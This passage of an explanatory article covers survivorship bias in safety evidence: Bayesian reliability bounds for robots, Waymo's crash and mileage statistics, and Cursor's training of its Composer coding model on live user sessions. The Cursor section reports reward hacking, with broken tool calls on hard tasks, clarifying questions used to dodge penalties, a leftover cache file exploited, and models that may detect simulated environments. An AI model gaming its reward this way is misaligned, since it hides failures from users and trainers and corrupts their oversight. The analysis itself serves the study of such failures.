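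Five years later, *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) extended the framework and used the risk estimate to choose the robot's plans. In the paper's simulation, an underwater vehicle inspects six of the chains that hold floating wind turbines in place and cleans them with a high-pressure water jet, which could badly damage a chain or the vehicle. Before each attempt, the software works out which plans for the remaining chains keep the chance of catastrophe below 5% and leave enough energy to return. At the third chain, all eight plans passed before the first attempt, seven passed after that attempt failed harmlessly, and five passed after the second also failed. The third attempt succeeded. The software ruled out more plans without having seen any damage, because each ordinary failure meant that the job would probably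 take more attempts and more energy.

### Beliefs that limit what the data can show

An assessor who doubts that any robot is perfectly safe will not give x = 0 much probability, but might be 90% confident that the risk is at most one in 1,000. With this kind of belief, data without catastrophes can improve the estimate only up to a point. In the 2023 framework, which uses rates per unit of time, the simplest version of the upper bound never falls below the assessor's threshold divided by the confidence in it. If the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most one catastrophe per 1,000 hours, the bound never drops below one per 900 hours, however long the robot operates safely. This is because the assessor has not specified how the 90% is spread below the threshold, so the most pessimistic prior puts all of it at the threshold.

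More detailed beliefs help, but conservative assessments still require many requests without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the most pessimistic prior consistent with an assessor's beliefs about any number of ranges of risk. In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 requests correctly. With Laplace's uniform prior, this takes 4,602 requests without a failure. It takes 46,861 if the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of risk and uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

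The most pessimistic prior also changes with the claim. To support 90% confidence in the next 500 requests, the uniform prior requires the same 4,602 clean requests, whereas the conservative method now requires 49,322. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's conservatism as relative, not absolute. The prior it uses does not represent anyone's actual beliefs, and a prior that is conservative for one claim may be too optimistic for another.

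If the assessor has stated only a probability that the program is perfect, a single failure disproves perfection and leaves no other stated belief about the program's reliability. The worst case is then a program that fails almost every time, and no number of later successes restores any confidence. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the program is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

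### Expanding a fleet on a clean record

The same mathematics can help a company decide how fast to expand. Companies often start with a few vehicles and add more if those have no accidents. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) study this practice in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They ask how much more a fleet with no accidents so far can operate before its chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit.

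Their calculation again starts from a probability that the system has no dangerous faults. It assumes that every trip has the same chance of an accident, that trips are independent, and that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. For a given initial confidence, the result depends only on the ratio of future to past operation. With 90% initial confidence, a clean record supports about 94% confidence that the system will have no accidents over five times as much operation as it has already completed. Starting from 92% raises this to 95%. For a future much longer than the past, the guarantee falls back towards the initial confidence, because a short record is little help in predicting a long future.

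A growing fleet uses up this allowance quickly. Suppose five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident, or 120 vehicle-months. At a ratio of five, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use it up in about 10 months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, it will take about 15 months. Accident-free operation during that time keeps extending the allowance.

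Bishop and colleagues think their assumptions suit machines with a fixed job in a controlled place, such as a driverless truck in a mine. Consumer cars are harder because their software changes often and relies on machine learning, so a high probability that it is perfect is implausible. They recommend using the method for these cars only in the early period, when an accident would be so alarming that losing all confidence is a sensible response. Later, even an acceptably safe fleet will have some accidents, which the method cannot yet handle.

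Even a machine that doesn't change may meet different conditions from one month to the next. Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, shows that the estimated risk per mile can rise after accident-free driving. Suppose a vehicle spends 5% of its time in fog, where the risk is one in 1,000 per mile, and the rest in clear weather, where it is one in 100,000. The average is about 6 in 100,000. Now suppose an accident-free month lowers both estimates by a fifth but also shows that the vehicle is in fog 20% of the time. The average rises to about 17 in 100,000. A model with a single accident probability would lower its risk estimate after the same month. The layered model for underwater robots avoids this mistake because it tracks how often the robot meets mud separately from what happens there.

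It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Popov reported in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that, for five hypothetical cars that drove 500 miles without an accident, conservative Bayesian inference gave only slightly more optimistic estimates than a model with separate conditions. With two accidents over the same distance, its estimates were so pessimistic that he considered the method useless.

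Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, opposes any expansion of deployment based on a clean record. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that this exposes other road users to undue risk, and that starting from a belief that the vehicle is "probably perfect" does not solve the problem. He makes the same objection to releasing software updates in phases.

The calculation by Bishop and colleagues supports his concern about the first users. With no past operation, five times the record is zero. If the company is 90% confident that its vehicle is faultless, the first trip carries a risk of up to 10%, because in the worst case a faulty vehicle always crashes. Bishop and colleagues give a real example of a system that always fails, the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket it flew on.

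The same three researchers take up this early period in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Suppose engineers claim that an aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, and they are 99% sure of the claim. If they are wrong, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. The upper bound for the next flight is then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000,

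which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so proving an even smaller figure with the same 99% confidence would not make the early flights any safer. Accident-free flights do bring the bound down, but somebody has to be on board for them. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much. That would put failures like the five lost robots back into the prior.

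An operator that sends an untested robot to the seabed mainly risks its own equipment, but on a public road much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it and who gain little from the resulting evidence. Koopman proposes basing each expansion on the safety case, the documented argument for why the vehicle is safe, rather than on accumulated miles. A company could then halt the expansion when it found a false assumption in the argument, without waiting for a crash.

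## Driverless cars: pooled miles, log detail and replayed collisions

In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. A car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 450 years to cover that distance, so nobody can learn from a single car whether it is less deadly than a human driver. Companies pool the miles of a whole fleet instead. Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, worked out how many miles this would take. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), took as their benchmark the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Solving the 3/n rule for n gives the distance that a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

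n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. If the cars were 20% less deadly than human drivers, a study would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety".

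The number of miles needed also depends on what the assessor believes beforehand. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applies conservative Bayesian inference to the same target. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

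### Where the largest fleet stands

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet was adding about 17 million miles a month. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares its total with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

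| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even a count of three serious crashes, with a 95% range extending to about nine, leaves a reduction of about 85%. The count could still rise, because Waymo takes crash severity from police reports and marks it as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report before publishing.

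Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot in Tempe, Arizona, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's report to the federal government. The rider was thrown into the path of another car and died. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks Waymo incidents, also lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025.

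The 275-million-mile figure therefore no longer applies, and if there have been only two deaths, the same demonstration takes about 580 million miles. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would result in about three deaths on average, and a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths 43% of the time. The record on deaths is thus compatible with a fleet much safer than human drivers and with one no safer.

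The deaths in Waymo crashes are a reason not to infer its death rate from its serious-injury rate. A matching 95% reduction would turn three expected deaths into 0.15, but at least two people have died. For human drivers, the same figures imply roughly one death per 20 serious crashes. Of Waymo's three serious crashes, one was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two were in San Francisco, so two of the three may have been fatal. However, the numbers are tiny, the national death rate includes roads that Waymo does not use, and in Tempe the motorcycle hit the Waymo.

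### What a pooled record adds and assumes

Besides adding volume, pooling preserves a record of a crash even if the car's hard drive is destroyed. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to a national database, but they don't require them to report how far the vehicles drive. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) removed hundreds of duplicate records from the database and judged that a typical driver would have reported 159 of the remaining crashes to the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, those of its former competitor Cruise in 50, and those of Zoox and other companies in 20. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. For the other companies, they had the equivalent of a list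 of lost delivery robots without a count of launches. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had logged more than 118 million driverless miles, but that the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told the newsletter that censors delete the public's posts about crashes. An outsider who judged Apollo Go by what remains online would have something close to a survivors-only log, in which the runs that ended in crashes are missing.

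A pooled rate is an average over the conditions that produced it. When Kalra and Paddock's report came out, Peter Bishop, who later co-wrote the study of growing fleets, wrote on an engineers' mailing list that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could gather the evidence needed to demonstrate the human crash rate in a year. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that those miles would have to cover the same conditions, with the same frequency, as the miles driven by humans.

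Waymo tries to meet this objection by adjusting the human benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in its San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in its Phoenix one. However, the adjustment does not account for the time of day, and the comparison leaves out freeways. None of the cities gets appreciable snow, and the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record is therefore good evidence about Waymo's present service, but much weaker evidence about how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

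Pooling can also make a short local record look stronger than it is. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human rate in both cities. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same 67 million miles, so the clean record there is strong evidence. In Atlanta they would have had about two over 8.6 million miles, and a fleet with the human crash rate would have had none about 15% of the time.

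A company must also decide which cities to include. In an earlier release, Waymo (2025) left the miles and crashes from Atlanta and Mountain View out of its combined figures because its cars had driven too little there. Such exclusions don't bias the figures as long as crashes don't affect how much the cars drive in a city. If a bad crash led a company to leave a city early, the city would stay below the mileage threshold and the crash would be left out, which would bias the figures.

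Software changes are harder to handle. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. More than a third of the miles date from 2026, but passengers ride with the current version. Suppose a new release runs the entire fleet for a month, about 17 million miles, without a death. On its own, that record supports an upper bound of 3 deaths per 17 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. Any stronger claim about the release relies on its resemblance to earlier ones. Waymo acknowledges that its crash statistics are not a test of whether a new release is safe, and it uses a separate approval process for that before deployment.

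### Failures with a shared cause

Every car in a fleet can have the same fault, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, which appears to have caused several crashes. Waymo had to recall its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally.

When runs can fail together, a million of them count for less than a million independent runs. Divide the log into groups of m runs that have something in common, such as a software release or a day's weather, and let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs in a group. For rare failures, r is roughly the chance that a second run in the group fails if the first one does. The number of failures in a group then has 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance that it would have if the runs were independent.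 The n runs in the log are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs, a figure known as the *effective sample size*.

For a million runs in groups of 1,000, with a correlation of r = 0.01, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the million runs count as about 91,000. If all of them were clean, the 3/n bound rises from 3 in a million to 33 in a million. Even this small a correlation means that when one run fails, about ten of the other 999 in its group fail too, on average. Failures then come in clusters of about 11. Because there are only about an eleventh as many clusters as failures, a fleet can easily go a long time without encountering one.

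Running more cars on the same release soon adds little, because the value of a group approaches a ceiling of 1/r independent runs as m grows. In this example the ceiling is 100, whether the release completes 10,000 runs or 10 million. Covering more releases, places and conditions raises the total far more than repeating the same ones.

For a log without failures, the formula tends to be conservative. If most failures would be isolated and a few huge clusters account for the correlation, a clean record is stronger evidence against isolated failures than the formula implies. It is still poor evidence about the clusters, which may be the catastrophes people worry about. A thousand clean groups show only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 groups contain a cluster. Nobody can estimate r from a clean log, because measuring whether failures occur together requires some failures.

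Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events, which is reasonable for ordinary crashes. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and those drivers had little in common. Crashes would not be independent if they came from a fault that appeared across the fleet on the same day, and the risk of such a fault can't be estimated from rear-end collisions, however many there are.

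Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who thinks that a system's decisions are probably independent but is not certain. They found that as clean decisions accumulate, the lowest confidence in the system that fits the assessor's beliefs rises at first, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. An unreliable system can have very long safe stretches if easy conditions persist, and even a good system makes an occasional error. An extremely long record without an error therefore begins to look more like an easy stretch than like good performance. The decline begins later when the assessor believes more strongly in independence.

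### Outcomes hidden by takeovers

Before a company removes the driver, it tests its cars with a trained operator at the wheel who can take over. When the operator takes over, the log records a safe ending but does not show whether the car would otherwise have crashed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that a falling rate of takeovers does not show that a car is getting safer, and that using the rate as a safety measure rewards companies for reducing takeovers rather than danger. Better software may also make operators trust the car more and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should.

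*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimates the collisions that human operators prevented by taking over from Waymo's driving software. The data cover 6.1 million miles driven with operators around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 miles without them. For each takeover, the Waymo team gave the software the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data from just before the operator stepped in, and simulated what it would have done over the next few seconds. They used the version that had been running in the car at the time, because Waymo had already used the same takeovers to improve newer versions, and testing one of those would have given a misleading result.

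The team then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user. An overlap did not always mean a collision, because the other road user might have reacted to the simulated car. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator saw that the pedestrian was not going to cross and kept driving. The car behind had no reason to brake, so its recorded path runs through the place where the slower simulated car would have been. In such cases, the team replaced the recorded path with a model of how the other person would have reacted. If there was still contact, the team estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

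More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. There were 47 contacts in total, 18 real and 29 simulated. None was severe enough to make serious injury likely, although one simulated collision with a car turning left across the Waymo's path came close. Eight contacts, five of them simulated, involved airbag deployment.

The three airbag crashes that happened amount to about 0.5 per million miles. Adding the five simulated ones raises the rate to 1.3, almost the same as Waymo's current benchmark of 1.32 for human drivers in Phoenix. The comparison is rough because the years and areas differ, but leaving takeovers out of the log would have made the 2019 car appear about 60% safer than human drivers when it was probably about as safe as they were. By June 2026, with nobody at the wheel, the rate in Phoenix was 0.30. The fall may reflect better software, an overly pessimistic simulation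 or both. The software has changed too much for later driving to show how accurate the simulation was.

The simulated results depend heavily on how the team assumed other people would react. In one late-night event, a car was driving the wrong way in the Waymo's lane. The simulated Waymo stopped in time, so whether they crashed depended on the other driver. The team judged that this driver was probably impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved, so it counted a collision at 29 miles per hour. It assumed that most other drivers would try to brake or swerve normally, within human limits on reaction time and steering.

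Each of these models gives one fixed response to a given situation, but real reactions vary. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 22 feet further if its driver reacts half a second later. Suppose that in each of 1,000 takeovers there was a 1% chance that the driver behind would have reacted too late to avoid a collision. About ten would have ended in a collision, but a model with a typical reaction time would produce none. This seriously limits what the models can show about catastrophes, which often require somebody to react unusually badly. Schwall and colleagues mention that probabilistic models could cover the range of reactions but would be more complex, and they describe their results as "informative, but not definitive".

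### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo (2021) also simulated its software in the fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, putting it in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In another 8% of the simulations in that second role, the outcome was much the same as in the original crash, and in all of these the car was struck from behind. Waymo cautions that it reconstructed the crashes from police reports alone and that results could vary.

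Using human drivers' fatal crashes makes up for the shortage of deaths in Waymo's own log, but the sample includes only crashes that a human driver failed to avoid. It leaves out situations that people handled safely but the software might not, as well as crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

Waymo's and Cruise's road records both include events that no one would have known to test for from replays of human crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In 2023, another driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. The replays are good evidence that the software avoids common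 human errors, but they cannot provide an overall death rate.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Even a complete log can lead to wrong conclusions if its entries are too coarse. Salako and Muhammad show this for a safety monitor, a program that checks each movement a car is about to make and either allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. They recommend logging every decision with the software version, the driving conditions and enough of the input to judge the decision later. The events that follow an allowed movement usually show whether the monitor was right, but judging an intervention requires simulating the movement that did not take place, as Schwall and colleagues did.

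The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Missed alarms are the more obvious route to catastrophe, but false alarms can also cause crashes by making the car brake needlessly. In one crash that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. A detailed log of 50,000 decisions might show two missed alarms and two false ones, while a coarse log would show four failures without separating the two types.

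In the main example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and believes that neither missed alarms nor false alarms can be rarer than one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). After roughly 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor can be 95% confident in a limit slightly above the original target. A single failure then lowers that confidence. With conservative Bayesian inference on the coarse data, it returns to 95% after about ten billion further correct decisions. When the analysis separates missed alarms from false ones, it takes about ten trillion.

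To convert those numbers to miles, suppose the monitor makes ten decisions a second in a car averaging 25 miles per hour. Ten billion decisions then correspond to about 7 million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in less than two weeks. Ten trillion correspond to about 7 billion miles, which would take the fleet 34 years at the same rate.

The gap arises because the limit is so close to the target. A monitor that just meets the target and one that just exceeds the limit fail almost equally often, so if all failures are alike, a single failure is hardly evidence for either. But suppose the failure was a false alarm. A monitor that meets the target might fail almost entirely by missing dangers and raise a false alarm only once in a quadrillion decisions, while one that exceeds the limit might fail almost entirely through false alarms. The observed false alarm would then be about 100,000 times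 as probable from the worse monitor, and it would take a great many correct decisions to outweigh that. The coarse analysis leaves out this possibility because its only unknown is the total failure rate.

The result is even worse for an assessor who has a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each kind of failure. A reliable monitor might then be incapable of false alarms, so a single false alarm permanently removes all confidence, as one failure did for the program that might have been perfect.

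Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the worst case only for a given model and given data. The assessor with the coarse log used the most pessimistic prior possible within the coarse model, but the guarantee did not extend to a more detailed model or log. The same problem arose with Popov's vehicle in fog, when its assessor used a single accident rate for all weather.

When there have been no failures, the coarse and detailed analyses agree exactly, since there is nothing to classify. Detail starts to matter at the first failure, when it may be too late to recover the inputs that would show what kind of failure it was. An assessor who has only a count can still be cautious by running the detailed analysis for every possible split between missed and false alarms and using the lowest confidence. Two failures, for example, could be two missed alarms, two false alarms or one of each. In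 the example with one failure, both possibilities give the same figure of ten trillion decisions, because the assessor's beliefs about missed and false alarms are identical. If the assessor had better evidence about one kind than the other, knowing which had occurred could reduce the miles needed by billions.

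## A coding assistant trained on its users' sessions

The delivery robots in the worked example came to favor route B because its losses never reached the log. Something similar happened when Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, trained a model on its users' sessions. The software that prepared the training data discarded one kind of failure, and the model learned to fail in that way.

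Jackson, Trapani and two colleagues described the episode in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company. SpaceX has also renamed the tool Grok Build, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026).

### From user reactions to a new model

Composer is a language model that works on a programmer's code through *tool calls*, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. The model attempts a task and receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore released Composer to real users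 and turned the users' reactions into rewards.

Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens, fragments of text read or written by the model, from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, whereas some other agents store their experience as text. Cursor then evaluates the new version and releases it if it is not significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

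Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor published no margins of error. The first two measures depend on the same kind of user reactions that the training rewards, so they are not an independent check on whether the code was good.

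GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that developer feedback has guided the company's custom models for code completion, which it evaluates partly by how many suggested characters users accept and keep. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source project that rebuilt a training loop like Cursor's, which learns from whether users accept or reject a suggestion. Cursor has since used such data on a larger scale. Its *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from developers' interactions with agents.

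### Broken calls that escaped the penalty

Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that don't exist, before training. An invalid call therefore never earned a negative reward, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks that it was likely to fail.

An invented reward shows the incentive. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one earns −1, and let q be the chance of success. On average, trying is worth

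q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

A session discarded because of a broken call is worth 0, so a broken call scores better on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success, q, is below 0.5. If q is 20%, an honest attempt is worth −0.6 on average.

Meanwhile, the model would appear from the log to be improving. Suppose users bring 1,000 easy tasks, on which Composer succeeds 90% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. If it tries them all, it completes 1,100 of the 2,000, or 55%. If it makes a broken call on every hard task, it completes only 900, or 45%, but its success rate in the training data rises to 90%.

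An action can become more common even when the training data contain no examples of it. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that broken calls would spare it a penalty, but they do not explain how training led to this. The explanation below is an inference from how such training generally works.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor had earlier used a *policy gradient* method to train Tab, its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. The model acts with some randomness, and training makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative reward less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, lowering some must raise others.

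Suppose Composer at first attempts hard tasks 99 times out of 100 and makes a broken call once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, about 20 of the 99 recorded attempts succeed and 79 fail. On balance, training makes attempts less probable, and some of the probability they lose goes to broken calls. Some may also go to other ways of attempting the task, but if those fail too, later penalties will make them less probable. Nothing makes broken calls less probable, so they keep whatever probability they gain.

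Some training methods compare each reward with the average across all tasks, which can make the incentive even stronger. Suppose Composer succeeds on 80% of recorded tasks, so that its average reward is 0.6. An attempt then becomes more probable only if its expected reward is above 0.6, while a discarded session still has no effect. Training therefore favors a broken call over an attempt on any task where the chance of success is below 80%. As the harder tasks drop out of the data, the average reward rises, and so does this threshold.

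Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, trying is the better choice whenever there is any chance of success. Cursor could make this fix because its own software had been removing the examples. An operator whose agent had wiped the server that held its log could not keep the missing examples this way, although a launch count would still show that runs were missing.

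Discarding overlong runs may create a similar incentive. Some developers leave a run out of training if it exceeds the maximum length, so a model that runs too long avoids a penalty for failing. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that discarding such runs made outputs grow too quickly. Other researchers had mixed results, and some saw better answers on shorter problems. Cursor found no benefit from discarding overlong runs in small trials and kept them.

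A model may not learn from a failure even when the failure is kept in the data. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a long session in which the model calls an unavailable tool, gets an error message and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of calls hardly changes the reward for the whole session. Cursor therefore began inserting a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the wrong call less likely, and Cursor then trains the model toward behaving that way without the hint.

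### Questions in place of risky edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward to stop the decline. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply without the change.

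Including all these sessions in the training data would not have changed the incentive, because the reward did not penalize an unwritten edit. Cursor also could not penalize every question as it had penalized every broken call, because asking is often better than guessing when a request is ambiguous.

The reward for Tab shows how a developer can use the same arithmetic deliberately. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, a suggestion is worth

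0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per opportunity hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

A small penalty for each question could set a similar threshold for Composer. With the invented rewards above, a penalty of 0.4 would make asking worthwhile only when the chance of a successful edit was below 30%. Cursor has not published the change it made.

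### Whether real users expose the gaming

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to earn rewards without doing what users want, because it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores the data. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. Real users complain when their work doesn't get done, so each attempt, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report".

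Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there to get a better reward. Tricks that work only in a simulator would not help a model when it is working with real users.

But developers can also catch cheating in simulations. During training, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that had been deleted from working programs. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how a deleted function had been declared. Cursor discovered this with AI agents that monitored the training.

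User reactions also did not automatically correct the behavior in Cursor's two live examples. Users presumably disliked the broken calls, but Cursor was discarding those sessions, so their reactions could not affect training. In the example with the clarifying questions, Cursor found the decline in edits through its own monitoring. Jackson and colleagues make their argument only for cases where the reward captures what users really want. Even in those cases, users can react only to problems they have noticed.

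### Damage found after the reward

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon for some damage to appear. Suppose a user asks it to speed up a nightly backup, and it does so by skipping any file that another program has open. The backup finishes sooner, so the user keeps the edit. Six weeks later a disk fails, and the company discovers that none of its backups contain the customer database, which was always open.

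That session would be missing from a survivors-only log, but in Cursor's training data it would probably count as a success, so training would make similar edits more likely. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor judges quality when it compares versions of the software around its models. Cursor checks how much of the agent's code remains after fixed periods, and a language model reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction. Heule and Katz consider it strong evidence that the agent did its job when a user moves on to the next feature, as the user with the faulty backup did.

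A late correction would also be hard to use. Policy gradient methods work best when the training data come from the version of the model they are updating. At one release every five hours, Cursor would have released about 200 more versions in those six weeks. It could add a similar backup task to its evaluations or simulated training, but it could no longer treat the failure as feedback on the current model.

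Users may also be noticing less. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, in Cursor's usage data, the share of developers who let agents commit code (save it to a project's history) without checking it themselves rose from 10% to around 40% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of AI-written lines still present after 60 minutes rose from about 76% to 81% in Cursor's figures. The code may have improved, but people are also more likely to keep code they have not read.

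Surveys by DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, give some reason to look beyond the first hour. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that in the 2024 survey, each 25-percentage-point rise in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery. The 2025 survey also linked AI use to greater instability, though teams using AI delivered more. These correlations do not show that AI-written code caused the instability, but a reward based on the user's first reaction could easily miss such problems.

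Some of the most harmful mistakes may happen in sessions that Cursor never trains on. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor does not train on customer data from users who turn on Privacy Mode. Organizations with the most sensitive code have the most reason to turn it on, so the training data may underrepresent organizations such as banks and hospitals.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because the user would be judging finished work instead of a single edit. This feedback could expose a feature that doesn't work, but the faulty backup would still look like a success until somebody needed to restore it.

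## Agents that learn from records containing no disaster

Cursor's live training changes the model itself, but many agents learn from past runs while the model stays the same. They keep notes on earlier tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task. If no disaster has happened yet, the notes describe none, and it is not obvious what an agent will learn from them.

Experiments with records containing no disaster have had conflicting results. Language models that read notes from harmless work then carried out more harmful requests. Simulated robots that learned from recordings with the falls cut out stayed upright longer, even when researchers trained them with the wrong rewards. The two kinds of learner differ in how they treat situations their records don't cover.

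### Notes from harmless work

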